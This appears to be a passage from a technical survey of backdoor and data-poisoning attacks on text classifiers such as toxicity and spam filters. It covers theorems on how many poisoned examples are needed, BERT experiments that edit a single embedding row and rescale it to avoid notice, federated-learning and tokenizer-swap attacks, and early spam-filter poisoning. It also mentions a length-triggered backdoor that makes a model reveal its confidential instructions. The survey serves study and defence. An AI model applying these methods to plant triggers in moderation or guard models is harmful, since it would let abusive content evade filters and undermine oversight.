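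Four theoretical papers examine this need for unused space in classifiers that receive a fixed vector $x$ and train weights on it, as a linear head does with frozen embeddings. In these papers, the trigger adds a vector to $x$, whereas a token inserted in a text moves the pooled vector part of the way towards the token's embedding, by an amount that depends on the text and is smaller for longer texts. The theorems also have some relevance to trained embeddings, because Zolotov and Kung showed that a fastText-type classifier is equivalent to one with a single weight per word. In that form, $x$ lists each word's share of the text, and a word that never occurs in the clean data has a coordinate that is zero for every clean text.

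### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when such an attack is possible. They assume that some classifier of the type being trained labels all clean data correctly, that the two classes are roughly balanced, and that the learner picks any classifier with the fewest errors on its training set. The attacker may use only triggers that leave the true label unchanged. Under these assumptions, a backdoor exists exactly when the problem has a nonzero "memorization capacity", which is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still labelling the clean data correctly. With a capacity of $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once, as *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) also states.

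If a linear classifier's vectors have $d$ dimensions but the clean data lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least $d - s$. An attacker can add any vector perpendicular to that subspace, and the classifier can learn to respond to it without changing its predictions on clean data. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$ and the classes are well separated, even a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the data lie. If the clean data instead completely fill a convex region, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has no spare capacity, and a backdoor that meets the paper's conditions is impossible.

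The theorem also gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough, up to an unspecified constant:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\text{VC} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is a standard measure of a classifier's flexibility, equal to $d + 1$ for linear classifiers with a bias. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in the formula, and Manoj and Blum point out that the number of poisoned examples matters even when they are a tiny fraction of the data. With 300 dimensions and both failure rates at 5 per cent, the formula gives about 6,000 poisoned examples before the constant. With one weight per word and a vocabulary of 100,000, it gives two million, while the example above took 132 updates. The formula gives such large numbers because it has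 to cover any learner that fits the data, including one that picks the worst classifier for the attacker. With gradient descent, the attacker needs far fewer poisoned examples.

When the embeddings are trained, the condition is easy to meet, because a word that never occurs in clean texts can take any weight without changing how those texts are classified. Averaging causes no difficulty, because the general theorem doesn't require the trigger to add a vector. When the embeddings are frozen, whether the condition holds depends on how much of the space the pooled vectors of clean texts fill. Even a capacity of zero wouldn't rule out an attack in practice, because the definition requires the backdoored classifier to match the true labels on all clean data, and a real attacker can accept a few extra mistakes.

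The paper also shows that a failure to fit the training set can warn the defender of poisoning. This result applies when the trigger can shift an input by no more than the margin, the largest gap that a linear classifier can leave between the clean classes and its boundary. If the learner limits the length of $w$ accordingly and there are enough poisoned examples, no permitted classifier fits the whole training set with the required margin. Averaging keeps the shift from a trigger small. With frozen embeddings of length at most 2.5, one token shifts the pooled vector of a 200-word text by at most 0.025. But real moderation data are noisy, and a classifier that never fits its training set perfectly would give the same warning without any attacker.

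### One poisoned example

A much smaller number can be enough. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds a single example and knows none of the clean ones. He knows only the training method, the number of clean examples $D$, the length $R$ that no clean vector exceeds, and a bound $B$ on the classifier's output. The learner minimises

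$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2 + C\sum \max(0,\; 1 - y\,f\cdot x)$$

where $f$ is the weight vector, labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and $+1$ is the attacker's label. This is the hinge loss, which falls to zero once an example is on the right side of the boundary with room to spare. The constant $C$ sets how much errors count against the penalty on large weights.

The attacker draws a random direction and places his example $x_p$ at a distance $r$ from the origin along it. In many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most vectors, so with high probability its cosine with every clean example stays below some small number $\tau$. The attack provably works if

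$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(D\tau R + \sqrt{D^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

The proof starts by assuming that training has finished but the poisoned example's output is still below 1. Its loss would then pull $f$ towards $x_p$, contributing $Cr^2$ along that direction. The clean examples can contribute at most $CD\tau Rr$ in the opposite direction, and the penalty on large weights adds less than 1 to that. When $r$ satisfies the inequality, $Cr^2$ is larger than these two opposing terms combined, so training can't have finished. The final classifier must therefore give $x_p$ an output of at least 1. At test time the attacker adds $B$ times $x_p$ to an input, which raises the output by at least $B$, enough to offset even the most negative output on a clean input.

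With frozen word embeddings, an attacker seems unable to reach the required distance. For 1,000 clean texts in 300 dimensions with $\tau = 0.25$, the cosine condition holds for all of them with a probability of about 99 per cent, and with $C = 1$ the poisoned vector must be 250 times as long as the longest clean one. But a mean-pooled vector can never be longer than the longest token embedding in the text, so an attacker can do no better than repeat one token with a long embedding. If twenty word embeddings of equal length point in random directions, their average is about 0.22 times as long as each of them, so a text that repeats one of those words would have a vector only four or five times as long as that average.

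That rules out the guarantee for this kind of classifier, but Peinemann and colleagues found that the attack worked at a much shorter distance on real data. They trained linear classifiers on about 2,000 examples from Spambase, a dataset that represents each email as 57 numbers, mostly word frequencies. With one poisoned example in the training data, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to every test email with the trigger. Neither the poisoned example nor the added trigger was longer than the longest clean vector. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the trigger had to be about four times that long.

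Spambase is the closest of their tests to text moderation, but the poisoned example in it could not have come from a real email. It used a random direction, which has negative entries in about half its coordinates, and no email contains a word a negative number of times. The experiment confirms the mathematics for vectors that an attacker can set freely, which a person submitting text can't do. The researchers also left open whether a filter for unusual examples would catch the poisoned one.

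A special case of the theorem is more relevant to trained embeddings. If the clean data have no component in the attacker's direction, they don't counteract the poisoning, and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$. The poisoned classifier then gives exactly the same results on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one. When the classifier has one weight per word, a token absent from clean texts is such a direction. Its share of a text is at most 1, when the text contains only that token, so one such text is enough if $C$ is greater than 1.

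The resulting trigger is weak, however, because training stops when the output for the poisoned text reaches 1, which leaves the token with a strength of 1. In the theorem, the attacker makes up for this by repeating the trigger at test time. To flip the verdict on a twenty-word message with a logit of 2 and no bias, he would need more than 40 copies, over twice as many as the message has words.

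This special case also shows that whether count or share matters depends on how the developer sets up training. Peinemann and colleagues add up the losses, so the size of the clean dataset drops out. If the developer instead averages the losses and uses weight decay $\lambda$, then $C$ is effectively $1/(\lambda D)$, and the condition becomes $r > \sqrt{\lambda D}$. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the threshold is 1 for 10,000 texts and 10 for a million. No text could reach the threshold in the larger dataset, and the trigger would end up with a strength of only 0.01.

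The paper extends the one-example result to neural networks with several layers, trained with squared error and without biases. The proof requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The result supports the idea that the weakness isn't limited to linear models, but it doesn't cover pretrained language models adapted for moderation.

### A stronger trigger in training can leave a weaker backdoor

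As the single poisoned example becomes more extreme ($r$ increases), the weight that training gives to the unused direction first rises and then falls. The weight is $Cr$ when $r$ is below $1/\sqrt{C}$ and $1/r$ above that threshold. It falls because an example far from the origin needs only a small weight to produce an output of 1. This decline doesn't weaken the attack described by Peinemann and colleagues, because their trigger at test time is a multiple of the poisoned example and grows with it. If the trigger at test time has a fixed size, making the poisoned example more extreme beyond that threshold weakens the attack.

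Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that a similar peak occurs in a much more general setting. Their clean data come from two bell-shaped clouds with opposite means and the same spread. The attacker takes a share $\varphi$ of the training set, below one half, from one class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ in a fixed direction and switches the labels. The number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the trigger's direction is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. The learner averages the losses and penalises large weights, so the poisoned share matters. For squared error, the average weight that training gives to the trigger's direction is approximately

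$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{K + M\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $K$ and $M$ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoned share and the penalty. The maximum is at $\alpha = \sqrt{K/M}$. With logistic loss there is no such simple formula, but the weight still peaks at a finite strength and then falls towards zero, at a rate no slower than $\ln\alpha/\alpha$.

The reason is the factor $p$ in the gradient at the beginning of this section. When the trigger dominates a poisoned example, a little weight on it is enough for the classifier to predict the attacker's label with high confidence. The loss is then nearly zero, so training adds little more weight. Flynn and colleagues also found that, with squared error, a larger share of poisoned examples increases the trigger's weight when $\alpha$ is small but can reduce it when $\alpha$ is large.

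The rise and fall also appeared in a deep network, a ResNet-18 trained to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. In these experiments, 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, the test trigger was held at a strength of 0.5, and results were averaged over 25 runs. Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger. According to the theory, this is because poisoned examples with a stronger trigger are easier to fit and distort the rest of the classifier less. A developer who takes high clean accuracy as a sign of clean data could therefore be most reassured when the training trigger is strongest.

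They did not test text, but a similar calculation is possible for a mean-pooled classifier, where the trigger's strength in training corresponds to its share of each poisoned text. The calculation uses the trained-embedding example again, with weight decay and a poisoned share of 182 times $\lambda$, and assumes that training runs until it converges while $w$ and the other words' embeddings stay fixed.

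| Trigger's share of each poisoned text | Final strength of the token |
|---|---|
| 1 in 201 | 7 |
| 1 in 51 | 26 |
| 1 in 21 | 39 |
| 1 in 11 | 33 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 |

When the trigger makes up half of each poisoned text, the classifier quickly learns to call those texts safe, but the token is then too weak to flip a normal twenty-word message on its own. When the trigger is only 1/201 of each text, the classifier still gives the poisoned texts a high probability of being harmful, so training keeps raising the token's weight, but each increase is tiny. The trigger becomes strongest when its share of the text is between these two. The exact share that makes it strongest depends on the invented numbers, so it doesn't apply to a real system.

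### Which direction, and how far

Flynn and colleagues also proved, for squared error, that a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction where the clean data vary least. They found the same in experiments on photographs with logistic loss and with the deep network. When clean examples hardly vary in some direction, or in the extreme case don't use it at all, the classifier's weight there has little effect on how well it fits them, so the poisoned examples can largely determine that weight.

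An earlier theorem reached the same conclusion by a different route. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied a trigger that adds the same vector in training and at test time, with a fixed share $\varphi$ of poisoned examples. They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks at least as fast, as the dataset grows, as an honest model's error on clean inputs. For a trigger long enough compared with the distance between the classes in its direction, they bound the error on triggered inputs by

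$$\frac{r_{\text{poi}}}{\varphi} + K\left(\frac{h}{\varphi}\right)^{a}$$

Here $r_{\text{poi}}$ is the model's ordinary error on the poisoned data, and $K$ and $a$ are constants that depend on the loss. The overlap $h$ is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. It is smaller when the trigger is longer or when the clean data spread less in that direction.

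For bell-shaped data, Wang and colleagues showed that even in the best direction the squared length of the trigger must grow in proportion to $\ln D$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. Going from 10,000 examples to a million therefore raises the necessary length by only about 22 per cent. If there is a direction in which the clean data don't vary, a trigger of any length succeeds. Both results assume a fixed poisoned share $\varphi$, and the researchers left open what happens as $\varphi$ shrinks towards zero. The bound is of little use there, because $1/\varphi$ equals the size of the dataset when only one example is poisoned.

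In their tests on CIFAR-10, raising the brightness value of a small square from 15 to 30 increased the backdoor's success rate from 87 to 99 per cent and clean accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent. The finding that longer triggers work better doesn't contradict the peak that Flynn and colleagues found, because here the trigger grew at test time as well as in training.

Wang and colleagues allow the input to be an embedding, so their theorem could apply to a frozen text classifier, but a token doesn't shift the pooled embedding by a constant vector. The shift is about ten times smaller in a 200-word text than in a 20-word text. The pooled vectors of clean texts also vary less as texts get longer, and their spread would fall by a factor of about three if the words were independent. Relative to that spread, the token's shift would be about a third as large in the longer text. An attacker can compensate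 by inserting more copies, at least until the trigger makes up most of the text.

A frozen embedding table also limits the attacker to one direction per token, whereas an image trigger can be almost any pattern of pixels. The directions in which clean texts vary least may not be close to any token's embedding. Combining several tokens gives the attacker more choice, but the average of their embeddings is still no longer than the longest one. The restriction matters much less when the embeddings are trained, because clean texts have not shaped an unused token's embedding, and training on the poisoned examples turns it towards $-w$.

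## Experiments that change the embedding of one word

An attacker who edits the embedding table of an averaging classifier can use the flip condition to calculate how strong the trigger must be. No such formula exists for a deep network. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers tested whether the same edit works when the embeddings feed into a deep network, and whether it survives when the victim continues training the model.

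Most of these experiments used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Its standard version has twelve layers and about 110 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Each token's embedding is a row of 768 of these numbers. To make a classifier, a developer adds a final layer to BERT and fine-tunes the model, which usually means training all its weights a little further on labelled examples.

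### Tampering before the victim fine-tunes

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied an attacker who publishes a tampered copy of BERT and cannot control what the victim does with it. Fine-tuning could erase the backdoor, so they prepared the weights in two stages.

The researchers first used a simple word-count classifier to find ten words typical of the label the attacker wants. They averaged the embeddings of those words and replaced the embeddings of five rare words, the triggers, with that average. Then they trained the whole model on data in which half the texts contained triggers. During training, they added a penalty whenever the gradient for the backdoor pointed against the gradient they expected from the victim's fine-tuning. To estimate the victim's gradient, they used either the victim's own dataset or a public one for a similar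 task.

They chose rare words to avoid notice and because fine-tuning would probably overwrite the embedding of a common word. As in the averaging classifier, a word that hardly occurs in the victim's data receives almost no gradient, so its embedding barely changes.

Two of the three tasks, detecting toxic posts and detecting spam, are forms of moderation. The table gives the results after the victim fine-tunes the model. Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the two classes.

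| Task | Data the attacker had | Attack success rate (%) | Macro F1 on clean text | Macro F1, untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | The victim's | 100 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Toxic posts | Jigsaw comments | 96.7 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| Toxic posts | Twitter posts | 100 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| Spam | The victim's | 57.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Spam | Another spam collection | 60.5 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

With the same triggers, an untampered model misclassified 7.3 per cent of the toxic posts and 0.4 per cent of the spam. The toxicity backdoor therefore worked almost perfectly, even for an attacker who had never seen the victim's data. The spam backdoor worked a little more than half the time. When the attacker had only the other spam collection, the filter became so poor on clean email that its owner would probably not have kept it.

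Kurita and colleagues inserted several trigger words into each text rather than one: three into each toxic post and 30 into each email, about one word in eleven in both cases. They suspected that spam was harder to attack because the emails contained such strong, repeated signs of spam. The flip condition is consistent with this explanation, since a higher original logit requires a stronger trigger or more copies.

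Replacing the embeddings made the most difference on spam, the hardest task. Without that first stage, the success rate on spam was 0.4 per cent, no better than with an untampered model. On toxic posts, with Jigsaw comments as the attacker's data, omitting the stage lowered the success rate from 96.7 to 80.4 per cent.

The backdoor was less durable when the victim fine-tuned more aggressively. Kurita and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with two and a half times the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size. On their third task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 63.1 per cent, and to between 50 and 56 per cent when the attacker had only similar data. On toxic posts, it stayed at 100 per cent with the victim's data and fell to 81.7 and 91.3 per cent with the two substitute datasets. The higher learning rate caused nearly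 all of the drop, probably by changing the layers above the embeddings, because fine-tuning hardly changes the triggers' own embedding rows. The harsher settings also lowered the untampered review classifier's accuracy by two points. There is no comparison for spam because training broke down at the higher learning rate.

Under the same harsh settings, replacing the embeddings without the second stage flipped only 30 to 39 per cent of the negative reviews, compared with 6.3 per cent for an untampered model. This is unsurprising because the average of ten favourable words' embeddings acts roughly like one more favourable word, which seldom makes a classifier label a hostile review positive.

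### One vector and nothing else

Yang and colleagues also changed only the embedding table, and only one row of it, but they searched for the best vector instead of borrowing one from existing words. In symbols, they looked for

$$e^{*} = \underset{\lVert e \rVert = \lVert e_t \rVert}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f(x \oplus t;\, e),\, y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is a text $x$ with the trigger $t$ inserted, $f$ is the classifier with $e$ as the trigger's embedding and all other weights fixed, and $y^{*}$ is the attacker's label. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier outputs any other label, so the formula gives the vector that most strongly shifts the classifier's output toward $y^{*}$, on average over many texts.

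The search uses gradient descent on texts with the trigger inserted at random places, but it changes only the 768 numbers in the trigger's row of the embedding matrix. In the averaging classifier, every step points along $-w$. In BERT, the direction depends on the text because the gradient passes through twelve layers, and the search has to find one vector that works for nearly all texts.

After each step the program rescales the vector to its original length, as the condition under "arg min" requires. The vector's effect therefore comes entirely from its direction. Yang and colleagues did this to make the change less conspicuous. A defender who sorted the table by length would find nothing odd about the row.

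A backdoor attack must make the trigger work without changing the classifier's verdicts on clean texts. Editing only the embedding of one rare word leaves nearly all clean texts unaffected, so the attacker doesn't need task data, only some text into which he can insert the trigger. If he retrained a whole sentiment classifier instead, he would need sentiment data to keep it accurate.

Yang and colleagues tested this with 20,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They justify the idea with a theorem that if the trigger forces the attacker's label on every possible sequence of words, it does so on any real dataset. This is true by definition, but no search can cover every sequence, so only experiments could show whether Wikipedia passages are a good enough substitute.

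The first experiments attacked finished BERT classifiers, which the victim would use without further training. The tasks were judging film and product reviews, deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). The attack inserted one trigger word per 100 words of text.

| Dataset | Average words per test text | Success rate, untampered model (%) | Success rate, vector learned from task data (%) | Success rate, vector learned from Wikipedia (%) | Clean accuracy before and after (%) |
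|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 20 | 8.96 | 100 | 100 | 92.55 → 92.55 |
| IMDb film reviews | 229 | 8.58 | 99.24 | 98.61 | 93.58 → 93.57 |
| Amazon reviews | 78 | 2.88 | 100 | 99.94 | 97.03 → 97.00 |
| QNLI | 38 | 0.12 | 100 | 100 | 91.56 → 91.56 |
| QQP | 22 | 0.06 | 100 | 100 | 91.41 → 91.38 |

Changing one row of the embedding table is therefore enough to control a classifier with twelve layers above that table. The small losses in accuracy must come from test texts that contain the trigger word. On the 400,000 Amazon reviews, a loss of 0.03 percentage points is about 120 reviews.

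For comparison, Yang and colleagues retrained all the weights on poisoned texts. When they used only Wikipedia passages, accuracy on IMDb fell to 50.08 per cent, no better than chance. They also planted five triggers in one model that sorted film reviews into five grades, with one trigger for each grade. All five worked nearly every time, and accuracy on texts without triggers remained at 54.59 per cent.

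The method did worst when the attacker learned the vector from short texts and used it on long ones. A vector learned from SST-2, whose training sentences average ten words, flipped 73.11 per cent of Amazon reviews, while one learned from the much longer IMDb reviews flipped 99.98 per cent. Learning the vector from Wikipedia passages of under 50 words gave poor results on IMDb and Amazon, while using passages of more than 200 words gave success rates above 90 per cent. The averaging classifier behaves in the same way, because training on short texts soon stops strengthening the trigger.

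None of these datasets comes from moderation, so the closest evidence for toxic posts and spam is still from Kurita and colleagues, who changed far more than one embedding row. Both groups also assumed that the attacker has write access to the model, and their results don't measure how often real attackers have it.

### How long the edited word keeps working

In a second set of experiments, Yang and colleagues had a simulated victim fine-tune the tampered model for three passes over clean data. The backdoor still succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time in all four combinations of SST-2 and IMDb as planting and fine-tuning datasets. The hardest combination was planting the backdoor with SST-2's short sentences and then fine-tuning on IMDb. Editing the single embedding row gave a success rate of 98.33 per cent there, while the rate for a backdoor from ordinary poisoned training fell to 34.60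 per cent. The two-stage method of Kurita and colleagues reached 98.21 per cent, but clean accuracy was five points lower.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) later retested the two-stage method in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. They planted the backdoor using SST-2 and counted how many copies of a trigger a text needed before the verdict changed. The method's effect depended more on the text outside the conditions its designers had prepared it for.

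| Fine-tuning task | Average words per text | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 23 | 1.00 |
| Amazon reviews | 99 | 2.35 |
| IMDb film reviews | 299 | 4.03 |
| Jigsaw toxic comments | 104 | 2.33 |
| Twitter abuse | 37 | 6.27 |
| Enron spam | 327 | 9.30 |

Longer reviews needed more copies, but reviews three times as long needed only about 1.7 times as many. In the averaging classifier, the number would have grown roughly in proportion to length. The short Twitter posts needed more copies than the long film reviews, so length was not the only factor. The Twitter task differed from the one used to plant the backdoor, which may have mattered more.

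Shen and colleagues also built a backdoor that needs no knowledge of the victim's task. They trained BERT to produce the same fixed output vector whenever a trigger was present, so that any final layer added later would receive that vector and give one label. This training changes weights throughout the network. The backdoor also worked on classifiers that average BERT's output vectors, where one or two copies of the trigger were usually enough to flip the label of an Amazon review of about 99 words. Averaging did little to dilute the trigger's effect because the trigger had already changed the other tokens' vectors.

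The researchers used this backdoor to measure how much clean training it takes to remove one. Fine-tuning on a few thousand Amazon reviews had little effect on most triggers. Some failed after 128,000 reviews, and none still worked effectively after 512,000. Repeating the same data was much less effective. Over 25 passes, the number of copies of the trigger needed rose at first and then levelled off. Few victims would have enough data, since most of the classification datasets the researchers checked on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data, had fewer than 100,000 examples.

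Shen and colleagues also found that even a very common word, which appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data, worked as a trigger, with an average of 1.72 copies needed. Words that expressed praise or criticism lost more of their effect. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes how the model treats words that matter to the task. However, an attacker who edits only one word's embedding still needs a rare word to avoid affecting ordinary texts.

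On access, the researchers showed only that publishing a tampered model is easy. They uploaded models openly labelled as backdoored to Hugging Face, where anyone could download them. Hugging Face confirmed that this was a serious threat.

### When many parties train one model

In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to several participants. Each trains a copy on private data and returns the changes, which the server combines before repeating the process. A dishonest participant controls only a small part of the training, so one might expect the honest majority to cancel out his changes.

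In federated learning, honest participants do little to undo an attacker's change to the embedding of a rare word. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, point out that these participants seldom have the word in their data, so the changes they return for its row of the embedding matrix are close to zero. With ten participants in a round, simple averaging reduces the attacker's change to a tenth, but the other nine participants' updates barely reverse it. Because the rest of the network keeps changing, the attacker searches for a vector that works with several recent versions of the shared model instead of only the latest one.

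The experiments used DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. One malicious participant in 100 was enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that sorts messages into twenty newsgroups. At the end of training, between 86.9 and 98.4 per cent of messages with triggers received the attacker's label, depending on how unevenly the topics were spread among the participants. Searching across several versions of the model accounted for 2.8 to 9.7 percentage points of these results. On SST-2, with a malicious share of 0.5 per cent, at least 98 per cent of texts with triggers received the attacker's label. The attack barely changed accuracy on texts without triggers.

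In the most extreme test, the attacker's share of participants was 0.1 per cent, and the attack's success rate on SST-2 still exceeded 90 per cent. That share equals a tenth of a participant, so Yoo and Kwak simulated it by limiting how many rounds the attacker joined. Under their formula, the attacker joins once every 100 rounds, or about twice in the 200-round experiment.

Checking each participant's model for lower accuracy did not reveal the attack. Limiting the overall size of each participant's change had little effect on the final backdoor, because the attack alters so few numbers. Taking the median of the changes instead of the mean stopped the backdoor. When most participants return almost zero for a row, the median is almost zero too, however large the attacker's change. The backdoor became noticeably stronger only when the malicious share reached 20 per cent. Combining the changes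 with the median took four to five times as long.

Yoo and Kwak acknowledge that their attacker must fully control his own part of the training, but they do not examine whether he could. They add that real systems can have more than 10,000 participants, so the share of malicious participants could be far smaller than any they tested.

### Later variants and larger models

An attacker can also give a word a different embedding without changing the model's weights. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has a dictionary that assigns each token a row in the embedding table. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, swapped entries in that dictionary so that favourable adjectives received the embeddings of unfavourable ones. In tests of BERT and two similar models on two sentiment datasets, this changed the verdict on 78 to 87 per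 cent of the texts containing those adjectives. The SST-2 figures are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that only 32 texts were involved. The method is weaker than a learned vector because it can only give a word the meaning of another word, but comparing the model's weights with the originals would show no difference.

Work on current language models has concentrated on whether backdoors survive repeated training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) plants a backdoor through film reviews, then fine-tunes the model on clean reviews, followed by programming and arithmetic. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) explains that this attack chooses trigger tokens whose embeddings are pushed in compatible directions by the backdoor and the clean task. The method resembles the penalty that Kurita and colleagues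 used in 2020, except that they fixed the trigger and adjusted the weights.

Backdoors do not always survive fine-tuning in these models either. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input instead of a token and makes the model reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated news-sorting task, the backdoor worked only about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted news with 91.55 per cent accuracy, against 91.68 per cent for one that had never had a backdoor, so its accuracy gave no sign that the backdoor still sometimes worked.

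The closest recent counterpart to the one-row edit is *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used a learned embedding to make four open reasoning models keep generating text up to their limit. One vector can therefore still redirect a much larger model, but this attack aimed to waste computing time. A guard model must judge text that may itself contain strong evidence of harm, and none of these experiments measured whether one edited row could override that evidence.

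## Experiments that poison the training data of small classifiers

A spam filter that learns from its owner's mail also learns from messages sent by strangers. Spammers could therefore supply training examples, but do nothing else to the filter, long before anyone planted a backdoor in a neural network.

### Spam filters that learn from incoming mail

The standard spam filters of the early 2000s worked by counting. From the mail that the user has already sorted, a Bayesian filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. It then combines the estimates for all the words in a new message using Bayes' rule, which becomes a sum when written in logarithms:

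$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{message})} = c + \sum_{t}\ln\frac{P(t\mid\text{spam})}{P(t\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

The constant $c$ depends on how much of the user's mail is spam. Each word has a fixed score and the logit is the total, as in a classifier that sums embeddings. But the scores come directly from the counts rather than from gradient descent, so anyone who can change the counts can change the scores.

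*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter, that Graham-Cumming had presented at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages through. In the second, he sent a single user 10,000 messages containing random words, each with a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived. He trained another filter on this feedback and found a small set of words that would get spam past that user's copy of POPFile. This attack worked but was impractical, and it fails if the user's mail program doesn't load remote images.

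As Graham-Cumming describes them, both attacks searched for words that already had favourable scores and did not change what the filter had learned. They would now be called evasion attacks, though people called such attacks "Bayesian poisoning" at the time.

His 2006 experiment did poison the training data. He set up an ordinary Bayesian filter that retrained itself on every message using its own verdict, and fed it 10,075 of his own emails, of which 3,417 were spam. He mixed in fake spam messages, each with a different made-up word as its entire body. The filter recorded each one as spam, so the total amount of spam in its records grew while the counts for real spam words stayed the same. If the total grows a hundredfold, a real spam word's score falls by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

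The attack needed 341,700 fake messages, 100 for each of the 3,417 real spam messages, to get 101 of the real ones past the filter. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. The attack used no trigger, since it weakened the evidence against all spam equally.

A few months later, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, needed only three messages. The attack worked because POPFile, unusually, counted every repetition of a word, whereas filters like SpamBayes checked only whether the word appeared. They took a spam message POPFile had caught and added one common, nearly neutral word 1,000 times. POPFile's estimates for this word were 0.464 for spam and 0.536 for legitimate mail, so each copy added $\ln(0.464/0.536)$, or about −0.14, to the logit. The logit fell from about 8.7 to about −134 and the message passed easily,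 though about 61 copies would have been enough.

Up to this point the filter's records were unchanged. The poisoning happened when the user corrected the mistake, as POPFile encouraged users to do, because the correction added 1,000 to the word's count in spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three messages of this kind, each repeating a different common word that also appeared in a certain legitimate email. After the user had marked all three as spam, POPFile classified the legitimate email as spam too. (The probabilities that the article prints for this email are identical to those for the spam message in its first example, which is probably a copying error.)

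The three words now worked a little like triggers for the verdict "spam". But legitimate mail is full of common words, so the user would soon have noticed the false alarms. Every label in this attack was also correct, because the three messages were spam.

### A backdoor from a hundred film reviews

Dai and Chen's 2019 experiment is an early example of a text backdoor planted through training data alone. They attacked an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. They trained it on 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the negative reviews, inserted the same sentence about going to see a film into each copy at a random point, labelled the copies "positive" and added them to the training data.

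The researchers tested three versions of the sentence, each on 300 negative reviews. The table shows the percentage that the network classified as positive, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned reviews | Share of training set | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 57.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 82.0 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| 200 | 2% | 96.8 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
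| 500 | 5% | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 83.5 and 84.4 per cent, compared with 84.5 for the untampered network. Dai and Chen give no attack success rate for the untampered network. It must have misclassified some negative reviews, so ordinary error may account for part of the lowest attack success rates.

The length of the trigger mattered only when there were few poisoned reviews. An averaging classifier would behave similarly, because each poisoned text strengthens every word of the trigger sentence and all the words count at test time. But the trigger consisted of everyday words, and an LSTM can also learn their order. The results don't show whether the network responded to the whole sentence or to a few words in it, so they are only indirect evidence about single tokens.

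### What makes a word a strong trigger

A classifier learns to rely on a word that occurs mostly in texts with one label. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, measured this with a z-score, a standard statistic for how far a count departs from chance. Suppose a share $p_0$ of all training texts has the attacker's label, and $f$ texts contain the word $t$, of which a share $\hat{p}$ has that label. Then

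$$z(t) = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f}}$$

If the word is unrelated to the label, $\hat{p}$ should be close to $p_0$ and $z$ close to zero. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which shrinks as the word becomes more frequent.

When half the texts have the attacker's label, the formula simplifies to the number of texts containing the word that have that label, minus the number that don't, divided by $\sqrt{f}$. An attacker who puts an otherwise unused word into 100 texts with this label gets $z = 100/\sqrt{100} = 10$. If 1,681 clean texts already contain the word, evenly split between the labels, the same 100 texts give only $100/\sqrt{1781}$, or 2.4, and the attacker would need about 463 to reach 10. A rarer trigger therefore needs fewer poisoned texts, which agrees with the earlier result that clean texts don't influence a token they don't contain.

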